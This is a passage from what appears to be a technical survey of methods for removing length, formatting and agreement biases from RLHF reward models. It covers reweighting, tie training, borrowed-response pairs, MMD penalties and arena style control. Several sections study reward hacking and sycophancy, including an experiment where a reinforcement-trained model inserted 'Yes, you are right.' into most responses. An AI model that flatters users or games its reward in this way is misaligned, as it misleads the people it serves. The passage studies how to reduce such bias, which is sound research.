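| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

Within the Gemma family, the weights worked about as well as on the original model, so a developer could compute them on a small model and use them on a large one. On Llama, the gain on Hard had a standard error of 1.6 points and may be close to zero. This supports the view that the right weight depends on the model as well as the data, and it means the compute-intensive step of calculating the weights may need repeating for every model family.

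### What the length-only comparison tests

Length has the strongest correlation with the patterning weights of any surface feature, so a simple rule based on length might do as well without any susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues built such a rule from z, the difference in word count between the chosen and rejected responses, measured in standard deviations from its average. The weight is

0.966 − (0.563 / 0.228) z = 0.966 − 2.47 z

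where 0.966 and 0.563 are the mean and standard deviation of the patterning weights and 0.228 is the size of their correlation with length. The rule applies to pairs with z between −1 and 1. All other pairs keep a weight of 1, because patterning does not give extreme weights to pairs with extreme length differences either. The table shows accuracy in a single training run.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
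|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning, three losses | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length rule overcorrected. The reward model became more accurate on Hard than on Easy, which means it now favoured short, plain responses. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points under the length rule and 1.5 under patterning, or 0.31 and 0.12 points respectively for each point gained on Hard.

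This rules out one crude explanation of patterning's results, but it is little evidence about propensity weighting. Dividing by the correlation makes the rule 19 times as steep as the straight line that best predicts patterning weights from length, which has a slope of −0.13. The rule's weight falls from 3.4 for a pair whose chosen response is one standard deviation shorter than average to −1.5 for a pair whose chosen response is one standard deviation longer, and it turns negative once z exceeds 0.39. With label swaps, the −1.5 becomes a weight of 1.5 in favour of the shorter response, so if the average length difference is near zero, both pairs favour the shorter response.

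Label-balancing weights are always positive, and the data determine their size. They can also account for formatting, which the length rule ignores. Wang and colleagues say that their rule is not a tuned length correction and that a gentler slope might give a stable trade-off. The informative experiment would be to train the same Gemma model on the same pairs, using label-balancing weights for both length and formatting.

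Such weights could also do too little. If length barely predicts the labels in the Skywork data, according to one earlier description, then balancing length would leave the weights close to 1, even though the unweighted model has a 45-point gap between Easy and Hard. Patterning can act on a bias like that because it measures the model's losses and does not need an imbalance in the labels.

### Using RM-Bench as both target and test

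The weights were derived from losses on RM-Bench, and success was measured by accuracy on the same benchmark, so the weights could overfit its 1,327 prompts. SteerRM, which edits a reward model's internal activations, gives an idea of how much this can matter. On one Llama-based model, it raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points using features found in separate data and by 13.2 points using features found in RM-Bench.

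Wang and colleagues acknowledge the double role and offer RewardBench 2 as the main independent check. But they consulted it when choosing the target and the strength, so they call it a validation benchmark rather than a held-out test. Accuracy on it also fell, so it shows only that the side effects were limited. The method itself offers some protection against overfitting, because all 74,508 weights are combinations of just three rows of measurements, which leaves little room to fit individual test items. The fifteen-observable target leaves more room, and it reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more, as one would expect if it fitted RM-Bench too closely. A stronger test would compute the susceptibilities on half of the RM-Bench prompts and measure accuracy on the other half.

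*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, even a new set, can show that a correction removed a bias instead of moving it to another feature. The proof constructs four cases with identical benchmark data, true rewards and reward models, before and after the correction, that differ only in the starting language model. Training against the corrected reward succeeds cleanly in the first case. In the second it improves quality but also shifts another bias, in the third it replaces one bias with another without improving quality, and in the fourth it makes the responses worse.

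The theorem explicitly covers RM-Bench and the headline accuracy of RewardBench 2, and it applies to both propensity weights and patterning. As a remedy, *Reward Bias Substitution* proposes optimising a language model against the reward model before and after the correction, then comparing the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of its output. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model against their reward models, though they propose using the behaviour of such a model as an observable in future work.

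### Weights learned from validation performance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, also let the effect on the model decide the weights, but their aim is to reduce the influence of unreliable data. Their reward model predicts numerical ratings of responses. It first makes several predictions for each response with random parts of the network switched off. The variance of these predictions is the uncertainty u. The disagreement q is the distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The initial weight is

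w⁰ = exp(u − γq)

where γ here controls the penalty for disagreement. Examples that people found hard to judge had an average u of 0.23 and q of 0.34, and examples with artificial noise in their ratings had 0.14 and 0.62. With γ = 1, these averages give weights of 0.90 and 0.62.

For style bias, this first stage can downweight the wrong examples. A reward model that already favours length may confidently predict a high rating for a padded response that people rated poorly. Uncertainty is then low and disagreement high, so the example loses weight. Inverse probability weighting instead gives the most weight to outcomes that contradict the cue.

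A second stage adjusts the weights to minimise

L_val(θ*(w)) + β Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

where θ*(w) is the model that results from training with weights w, L_val is its loss on a separate validation set, and β sets how closely the weights stay to their initial values. Zhang and colleagues update the model and the weights in alternation, which takes about 3.5 hours per pass through the data instead of 2.4. With 3,500 validation examples, their 12-billion-parameter model scored 90.2% on the original RewardBench, compared with 85.3% for ordinary training on the same examples. The initial weights alone gave 86.4% and the second stage alone 89.1%, so most of the improvement came from validation performance.

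To save computation, Zhang and colleagues learn only one weight for each of five datasets. A single weight cannot separate the pairs within a dataset that encourage a preference for length from those that discourage it. During training, the weight of OffsetBias fell from 0.16 to 0.06, which they interpret as a sign of noisy data. Patterning with three losses gave OffsetBias pairs an average weight of 1.05, above the overall average of 0.97. The validation examples in DORM come from the same five datasets as the training examples, so a style cue that predicts ratings in the training examples will usually predict them in the validation examples too. Relying on that cue then lowers the validation loss, but it raises the loss on RM-Bench's Hard pairs.

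## The case for new pairs or a corrected model instead of weights

Weights only change how much each existing pair counts. If the data has no pair in which a short correct response beats a long wrong one, reweighting can't add one. The alternative is to build the missing pairs or to change the reward model so that it stops responding to length or style.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, picture natural responses as points on a surface in a space of length and content. Moving along the surface to a longer response usually changes the content too. A deliberate rewrite can move off the surface by changing only the length, which gives the reward model a comparison that is rare in collected data.

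### Responses borrowed from other prompts

The easiest way to make new pairs is to recombine existing responses. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four borrowed from two other prompts. These six responses make 15 pairs: the original, eight that match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and six that match two borrowed responses. In the eight mixed pairs, *RRM* always labels the prompt's own response the winner, because even a rejected response is at least on topic. It labels the six borrowed pairs as ties.

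For example, a short answer about physics might beat a long, bulleted answer about tax returns on a question about Schrödinger's cat. Across the mixed pairs, every response wins four times on its own prompt and loses four times on other prompts, so its length, bold text and stock phrases appear equally often on the winning and losing sides. Weighting would require someone to name and measure these features, which is unnecessary here.

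Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They took a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which this model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the new data the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

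Retraining raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from difficult chat prompts (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to label training data for a language model and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares their responses with GPT-4's. ODIN, the other method in the table, trains separate outputs for quality and length and uses only the quality output.

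| | Plain reward model | ODIN | RRM | RRM without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, adjusted for length | 33.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Raw win rate | 41.1% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 43.2% |
| Average length in characters | 2,416 | 1,559 | 1,723 | 1,722 |

The language model trained with RRM wrote responses almost 30% shorter and still won more often, even without the length adjustment. The ties made little difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the mixed pairs.

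These results do not show that borrowed responses work better than weights, because Liu and colleagues did not test a weighted version of the original data. Their reward model also trained on more than three times as many pairs as the plain one. In addition, a mixed pair shows only that a relevant response is better than an irrelevant one, not which of two relevant responses is better. This may partly explain why reasoning suffered, although Liu and colleagues suggest that surface cues affected mathematics and code less to begin with.

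The method also doesn't correct for agreement with the user. Agreement depends on what the user said in the prompt, and a response borrowed from another prompt rarely agrees or disagrees with any of it. Flattering and honest responses to the right prompt therefore both win all their mixed pairs. The method can balance stock phrases of praise, but not endorsements of a user's mistakes.

### Rewriting for length or for content

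Kim and colleagues build their pairs by rewriting responses to change either the length but not the meaning, or the meaning but not the length, for instance by removing details or substituting wrong information. They sort responses into five groups by length and treat those in the same group as equally long. They first use the length rewrites to find pairs in which changing the length reverses the reward model's preference, then retrain the model on selected rewrites. They report that this reduced length bias in the rewards and led the language model to write more concisely.

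They argue that when two responses are equally long, any preference between them must come from content, so repeated training on such pairs teaches the model to judge content. This seems right but incomplete. If a reward model adds a bonus for length to a score for content, the bonus cancels when the responses are equally long, so training on the pair doesn't directly change the bonus. It helps indirectly, by making the content score more useful for lowering the loss. Training on pairs that differ only in length changes the bonus directly.

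The method assumes that a rewrite can change one factor and leave the other alone. Reber and colleagues used double rewrites because single ones often change both. Two responses of equal length can also differ in formatting or tone, so a preference between them can still reflect one of those cues. Each rewrite also needs a call to a language model, which takes far more compute than calculating a weight.

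### Why a tie acts only on the cue

The best theoretical case for adding pairs comes from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a cue. They label one response the winner in a random half of the ties and the other response the winner in the rest, so the ordinary log loss needs no change.

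To see how reliance on a cue arises, suppose a reward model scores a response as a × quality + b × length. Let c be the difference in quality and s the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss on a pair is then −log σ(ac + bs). At the start of training, a and b are zero, and the derivative of the average loss with respect to b is −½ E[s], where E is the average over pairs. If chosen responses are longer on average, the first training step therefore raises b.

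Training stops when the average slopes reach zero. For small score differences, σ(t) is close to ½ + t/4, and the conditions become

a E[c²] + b E[cs] = 2 E[c]

a E[cs] + b E[s²] = 2 E[s]

Now choose units in which E[c²] and E[s²] are both 1, and write ρ for E[cs], which measures how far quality and length go together. Solving for b gives

b = 2 (E[s] − ρ E[c]) / (1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms in the general version of this formula, either of which alone makes b non-zero. The first is the mean difference in the cue, E[s]. The second is leakage, in which a cue that correlates with quality gets some of the credit for quality.

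The formula contains only averages, so more pairs from the same source do not help. They make the estimates of those averages more precise, but the model still settles on the same b. Moya and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data in which the cue predicted the opposite label after training. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on the reversed data levelled off just below chance.

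The two mechanisms can also cancel. If labellers respond only to quality, and length rises in proportion to quality, then E[s] equals ρE[c] and b is zero, even though chosen responses are longer. In that case, length doesn't help a model that measures quality exactly to predict the labels. So even if chosen responses are longer on average, a reward model won't necessarily learn a length bonus, and reducing the average length difference to zero is not always the right correction.

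A tie has a quality difference of zero, so it adds nothing to the terms that contain c. Because ties are labeled at random, s averages to zero over them, but s² is positive whichever response wins. Adding ties therefore raises only the coefficient of b in the second equation, which increases the penalty on any length bonus.

The table compares this effect with those of the two kinds of weights. It gives the values of a and b from the equations for E[c] = 0.2, E[s] = 0.16 and ρ = 0.5, assuming both differences are normally distributed. In the last row, 30% of the data are ties whose average squared length difference is five times that of ordinary pairs.

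| Training data | a, for quality | b, for length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Content-balancing weights | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Entropy balancing on the length difference | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Ordinary pairs plus ties | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Content balancing leaves the labellers' own response to length in place, and label balancing turns the length bonus into an equally large penalty. Ties bring b close to zero but cannot push it past zero, and they move a towards 0.4, the value a model without access to length would learn. Ties are therefore better than either kind of weights when the aim is a reward model that ignores length.

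Weaker weights could do the same. Halving the multiplier in the entropy-balancing weights would bring b almost exactly to zero here. But to choose that multiplier, we need to know how much labellers respond to length at equal quality, which requires a measure of quality. Building a tie also requires one, since someone has to judge that two responses are equally good.

### Hotels with irrelevant lobbies

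Moya and colleagues tested ties on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, trained with DPO to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, including the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, did not affect quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the 5,000 training pairs. Each informative tie paired two nearly equal hotels, one with the best values of all seven attributes and the other with the worst, and they picked the winner at random. In the uninformative ties, the attributes still correlated with quality. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases.

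| | Attributes track quality | Attributes unrelated to quality | Attributes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy on reversed data by 22.5 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary data. In separate runs that varied the share of ties, the first 10% produced half of the total gain. Ties also helped a small neural network that received quality and cues scrambled together. Its accuracy on reversed data levelled off at around 25% without ties, even with 128,000 pairs, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

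The hotel experiment had no weighting baseline, and its data would have been a hard test for one. When a cue tracks quality almost perfectly, few pairs contradict it, and those few would need very large weights. In open preference data, length predicts the label only weakly, so many pairs contradict it. The hotel experiment therefore shows what ties can do when there are almost no contrary pairs to upweight, which is not the case with ordinary length bias.

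Real ties will also be less exact than those between invented hotels. If the average squared quality difference in the ties is a tenth of that in ordinary pairs, a falls from 0.38 to 0.36 in the example above, because random labels on unequal responses train the model to give quality less weight. If the ties differ in quality as much as ordinary pairs do, a falls to 0.26, below its value without any ties.

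In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, one commenter pointed out that developers can only match responses on how good they look to a careful judge. Someone replied, agreeing that ties cannot take a model beyond that judge's standard but arguing that they still reduce the weight on whatever impresses a hurried judge.

### Choosing which ties to use

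Ties vary in how much they help. In the follow-up paper, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out the effect of each one. If the current model scores the first response m points above the second, the gradient from a tie, averaged over both orders, is

½ tanh(m/2) · d

where d is the difference in the cue. A model that scores the two responses equally has nothing to learn from the tie, and a larger gap produces a stronger push.

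How much that push reduces reliance on the cue also depends on its direction and on how the rest of the model adjusts. Moya and colleagues calculate this from the gradient of each tie and the curvature of the loss. Like patterning, the calculation predicts the effect of a small change in the training data. In simulations with a linear model, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of the ties.

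As a shortcut, they also suggest training a model without ties, scoring both responses in each candidate tie, and keeping the ties with the largest score gaps. Under a Gaussian model of the cue differences, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m tanh(m/2), where m is the gap. A tie with a gap of 2 points therefore has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 0.5.

The shortcut did at least as well as the full calculation on both language-model tasks. With 500 ties on a version of the hotel task, it reached 92.1% accuracy on reversed data, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. The second task paired safe responses with unsafe ones, and the safe response usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Each tie matched a safe response with a copy that had no emojis. The shortcut reached 68.4% on this task, compared with 59.3% for ties chosen at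 random.

Deleting emojis leaves the rest of a response intact, but most rewrites are more likely to change something else. If a rewrite meant to shorten a response also drops an important step, a good reward model will score the two versions far apart. The shortcut would then rank that pair among the most valuable ties and train the model to treat the incomplete response as equally good. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties. Until someone solves this problem, the pairs with the largest score gaps need checking before training, because they may contain the worst rewrites.

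### Ties that the data already contain

Some datasets contain many ties by accident. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) train language models to answer questions about documents the models have studied. The chosen response is a reference answer, and the rejected one is the model's own attempt. On questions about long stories, about two-thirds of the attempts were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO treats these correct attempts as worse, so the model learns to avoid its own style along with the facts it got right.

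Yamamoto and Kawahara have another language model judge which attempts are correct, then reverse the labels of the pairs containing those attempts. If a share p of the attempts are wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With 100 wrong attempts and 200 correct ones, the weight is 0.5. The 200 reversed pairs then have the same total weight as the 100 ordinary pairs, so their opposite preferences about the reference style cancel out. The factual differences don't cancel out, because they occur mainly in the ordinary pairs.

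They argue that lowering the weight of the style-only pairs could never achieve this, because the remaining pairs would still favour the reference style. This is correct for their data, where all reference answers follow one template and all rejected answers come from one model, so the style difference has roughly the same direction in every pair. No average of these differences with positive weights can then be zero, so entropy balancing has no solution. In ordinary preference data, by contrast, the shorter response often wins, so some of the length differences already have the opposite sign.

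On the story questions, the starting model scored 56.2% and style-debiased DPO scored 59.2%. The closest comparison to weighting was ordinary DPO without most of the style-only pairs, which scored 56.5%. When Yamamoto and Kawahara removed only the reversal from their method, it scored 55.8%. But that run used a higher learning rate, at which the full method scored only 56.6%, and results varied by about 1.75 points between random seeds. The evidence for reversal is stronger on a second task, about facts that change over time, where the starting model scored 88.5%, ordinary DPO 73.8%, and the reversed version 98.2%.

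Reversing labels has side effects that weights alone do not. The chosen answers all ended the same way, so penalising them in most pairs taught the model not to stop, and early versions repeated a sentence until they reached the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara had to leave the end marker out of the loss. Unlike random labels, reversal also relies on the style difference being the same throughout the data. They have not yet tested random labels on the same pairs.

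### Penalising dependence between reward and cue

A developer can also leave the pairs alone and change what the reward model is trained to do. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into groups by the cue, for instance by length, and add a penalty when the distribution of rewards differs between groups:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ Σ MMD(group m, group m′)

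The sum is over pairs of groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. One version compares all responses, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones.

They tested both penalties on sycophancy by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of the test prompts. The penalty on all responses lowered this to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty lowered it to 19.8%.

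The test measures the use of a phrase more than sycophancy. The user suggested the correct answer in every prompt, so telling the user they were right was also true. A model could pass by dropping the phrase and still endorse mistakes in other words. Wang and colleagues also did not include a reweighting baseline, which would have been easy to try. Giving the two kinds of pairs weights of 0.63 and 2.5 would have made the phrase independent of the label and kept the effective sample size at 64% of the actual one.

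The penalty can remove reward for real quality when quality correlates with the cue. In the hypothetical dataset, a strong model writes 80% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones. A perfect reward model that gives the strong model's responses one point and the weak model's none would average 0.8 on long responses and 0.2 on short ones. The penalty would apply to this gap of 0.6 even though the reward doesn't depend on length. The conditional version would still penalize a gap of 0.44 among the chosen responses and the same gap among the rejected ones.

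Something like this may have happened in one of their experiments, in which models classified film reviews as positive or negative and the cue was whether a review mentioned a topic such as music. The conditional penalty cut the measured bias for music from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. The other version of the penalty reduced the bias only to 9.5 and raised accuracy to 88.4%. On restaurant reviews the conditional version did well on both bias and accuracy, so the loss of accuracy is hard to predict.

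Weights can fix the penalty. With content-balancing weights, the strong and weak models contribute equally to the long and the short responses in the hypothetical dataset, so the perfect reward model gives both groups the same average reward and incurs no penalty. Makar et al. and Puli et al. applied their penalties to weighted data for a similar reason.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* presents DIR, which penalises the mutual information between the reward and the cue. Mutual information is another measure that is zero only when the two are independent, so penalising it runs the same risk of removing quality. Like weights, such penalties need a list of cues. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* instead treats verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as instances of one general problem with shortcuts.

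### Correcting the model after training

Other methods correct the finished reward model as it scores a response, without retraining it. SteerRM achieved its gains on Hard pairs by suppressing internal features that respond to style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces CIRM, which also intervenes at this stage. Developers can apply such corrections to a published reward model even if they don't have the data behind it, which they would need for reweighting.

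Corrections to a trained model inherit whatever it has already learned. If a network has used length as a stand-in for thoroughness, suppressing its response to length does not teach it to recognise thoroughness. Weighted training at least encourages the network to learn a better signal, although it may not learn one.

A correction that works on the cue it targets can also change the responses in unintended ways. Yamamoto and Kawahara compared their method with SamPO, a version of DPO that removes the influence of length by comparing equal numbers of tokens from both responses. SamPO raised accuracy on the story questions by 1.1 points over the starting model, but its responses shrank to two words, a label and the letter of the answer. The language model trained with reversed pairs wrote about 200 words and explained its answer before giving it.

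## Should length, formatting and agreement be removed at all?

Whether a two-word answer is an improvement depends on why people chose longer ones. The graphs below show the three possible reasons, with arrows running from causes to effects.

| Why longer responses win | Causal graph |
|---|---|
| They tend to be better for other reasons | length ← strong writer → quality → label |
| Labellers reward length itself | length → label |
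| The added length is useful | length → quality → label |

Labellers may favour longer responses for three reasons. Strong writers may write responses that are both longer and better, in which case padding a weak response would not win it any votes. Labellers may also like length itself, so that padding does help. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, tested annotators with deliberately flawed answers and found that they rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Finally, the extra length may be useful because it includes something the reader needs, such as a proof step that a shorter response omits. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes length as a mediator of several mechanisms at once, so real data probably mix all three.

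A reward model should reward useful additions, but it should not treat length as a sign of the writer's skill, because a language model can add words without adding skill. Whether it should also reward readers' taste for longer answers is disputed. Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the reward when answers are equally correct, though rewards may still be related to length overall. That target suits their school mathematics problems, where a short correct answer is complete. It suits medical advice less well, because one correct answer can leave out more than another.

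### A length penalty that no labeller had

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a longer and a shorter response, and the longer one is better in 800 of them. Labellers aren't influenced by length and pick the better response 90% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. The longer response still wins 740 times, 720 when it is better and 20 when labellers pick the worse response.

Label-balancing weights are 0.5/0.74 = 0.68 for pairs where the longer response won and 0.5/0.26 = 1.92 for the rest. Content-balancing weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for pairs where the better response is longer and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the rest.

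| How often the better response wins | When it is longer | When it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 90% | 90% |
| Label-balancing weights | 76% | 96% |
| Content-balancing weights | 90% | 90% |

The label-balanced percentages correspond to log-odds of 1.15 and 3.24. A reward model with a perfect measure of quality would fit them by adding 2.20 points to the better response and subtracting 1.05 from the longer one. This gives 2.20 − 1.05 = 1.15 when the better response is longer and 2.20 + 1.05 = 3.25 when it is shorter, which matches up to rounding. For two equally good responses, the model would predict that the longer one loses 74% of the time, although no labeller had this aversion to length.

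Real networks measure quality imperfectly, which changes the comparison. The table shows how many points the longer response gets for its length, depending on how often the network can identify the better response.

| Weights | No measure of quality | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Label-balancing | 0 | −0.38 | −1.05 |
| Content-balancing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

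Label balancing gives the right result only for a network that cannot see quality at all, and the penalty grows as the network gets better at judging. Without weights, the error runs the other way and shrinks as the network improves. A developer with a good base model may therefore do more harm with label-balancing weights than with none. (The length-only rule that Wang and colleagues compared with patterning also overshot, but its slope was set by hand.)

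The zeros for content balancing assume that the developer knows which response is better in every pair. If the developer's ratings are right 90% of the time, the longer response is still the better one in 64% of the weighted pairs, down from 80% but well above half.

Content balancing also fails to remove labellers' preference for length itself. Suppose length and quality are unrelated, and labellers pick the better response 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter. Content-balancing weights are then all 1, so they leave these rates unchanged, while label-balancing weights move them to 86% and 78%. For a network that measures quality perfectly, label balancing reduces the length bonus from 0.67 points to 0.27. It therefore removes too little of the bias in this case, although it removes too much when labellers prefer longer responses only because they are better.

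In the first example, the longer response could equally have been better in 800 of the 1,000 pairs because its extra words supplied something the shorter one lacked. The counts, weights and learned scores would be the same. Content balancing would still reward the useful additions, but only as far as the network can detect them without relying on length. Label balancing would subtract 1.05 points from a response for including them.

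Fein and colleagues cite earlier findings that length corrections often overcorrect and hurt later performance. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) attribute length bias to the false assumption that people always prefer longer responses, and propose replacing uniform correction with an adaptive one.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Most of the evidence on what people reward comes from arenas, voting sites such as Chatbot Arena. Operators of these sites adjust for style by regression instead of weighting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, called style control, for Chatbot Arena. The usual ranking gives each language model a strength β in a Bradley-Terry model. Style control adds a term for differences in style:

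P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z contains the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ contains the estimated effect of each. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The adjusted ranking uses β and leaves out γ.

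Length had the largest effect. Its coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time against an equally strong model. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the regression left out length and 0.031 when it included it, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because lists appear in longer answers. After the adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

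Developers can apply the same adjustment to a reward model by adding a style term to the score during training and discarding it afterwards. In the worked example, if the network is right about quality 90% of the time, the length term would account for 0.67 points, and discarding them would leave neither a bonus nor a penalty for length. But a network that reads the full text can also detect length, so the bonus may remain in the network's own score. The discarded points would also include credit for any useful content that the network had failed to recognise.

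Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, tried style control on a language-model judge. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detailed answers raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. Style control removed this advantage, with the detailed version scoring 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. A version with more Markdown fell from 44.9 to 34.9 after the adjustment, about seven points below the ordinary version's adjusted score. The same model wrote all of these answers, so the drop suggests that the adjustment penalised formatting too heavily, unless the extra Markdown also made the answers worse.

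The most detailed recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which covers 137,293 votes on French conversations with 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It measures only the text visible when the user voted.

In a regression on bold text alone, a difference of one standard deviation went with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when other formatting was included, and to 11% when length, readability and vocabulary were added too. Odds 11% higher raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. In this last regression, length went with 8.3% higher odds, and lists no longer had a significant effect. Variety of vocabulary had a larger association than any of these, at 16.8%, and it is hardly related to length. Few developers would call varied vocabulary a bias, but the regression gives no basis for treating it differently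 from bold text.

These small associations add up when some models use much more formatting than others. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

### Why votes alone cannot separate bias from value

Zilinskas and colleagues found that models that used more formatting had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). They point out that this could be because bold text sways voters whatever the answer says, or because better models structure their answers more clearly.

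They also compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If formatting only misled voters, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to measured capability, but the adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models, and none of the seven drops was statistically clear, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that formatting is pure bias.

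Model identity is also a poor control for the quality of a single answer, because a model's strength β measures only how good its answers are on average. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had a language model score the accuracy of 256,634 Arena responses. Differences between the models' averages explained only 9% of the variance in those scores. If a model's more accurate answers are also its longer ones, style control will count some of that accuracy as an effect of length. LMSYS gave a similar warning about step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

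Measuring the content of each response helps separate a preference for length from a preference for what the added words contain. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers, judged by 102 researchers who could check the cited sources. After controlling for citations and the amount of content unique to each response, an answer one standard deviation longer was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Extra content raised the chance by 4.2 points. The researchers apparently valued the added content and cared little about length itself. Two of the four language models that judged the same pairs, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers even with these controls. Data labelled by such models may therefore need a length correction that expert labels do not.

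*Reward Bias Substitution* formally defines a feature as spurious if the true reward, given the prompt and all the other features, doesn't depend on it on average. Preference data alone cannot fully identify which features meet the causal version of this definition. That requires outside evidence, such as trusted labels or an intervention that changes one feature.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the content fixed. This would show whether formatting changes votes, but not whether the change is a mistake, because formatting can help people read. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved how well people remembered and applied what they had read. A voter who prefers the version with headings may have understood it better.

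### Preferences that vary with the prompt and the reader

Users may genuinely prefer longer responses, but the strength of that preference varies by prompt, so a reward model should not give length the same bonus on every prompt. Fradkin and colleagues estimated Arena users' preferences from 115,396 comparisons, holding judged accuracy, other style features and the identity of the model fixed. On an average prompt, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. On prompts one standard deviation higher on a scale they derived from the prompt's text, it wins 66% of the time. For comparison, a response with a perfect accuracy score of 10 beats one with a score of 7 57% of the time.

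The 60% may partly reflect a preference for useful content rather than taste alone, because an accuracy score can miss a helpful example or a more complete list of options.

The effects of other features also depend on the task. In the Compar:IA data, code blocks helped in coding and translation but hurt in writing tasks. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. Arena's *Sentiment Control* found that answers with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

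A single weight for length would average over differences between prompts. The model that computes the weights should therefore take the prompt as an input, although this leaves fewer comparable pairs for each kind of prompt.

Readers also disagree about length and formatting. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter responses, 42% prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emoji. Some of this variation may come from one person wanting different things at different times, because the statistical model treats every comparison as independent. They also simulated a system that picks among responses from ten language models. It beat the best single model 54% of the time when it used only the prompt, and 65% when it also used the user's tastes. Adding those tastes to the best single model's instructions worked about as well.

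Disagreement among users weakens the case for keeping an average preference for formatting in a shared reward model. A bonus for a feature that nearly half of users dislike makes the assistant worse for them, and the language model may learn to overuse that feature during training. Users who want tables or emoji can still get them by asking. The argument is weaker for length, which most users seem to like.

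### Agreement is right when the user is right

Agreement needs separate treatment because its value depends on whether the user is right. For example, a response that confirms a user's calculation is accurate if the calculation is correct but sycophantic if it is wrong.

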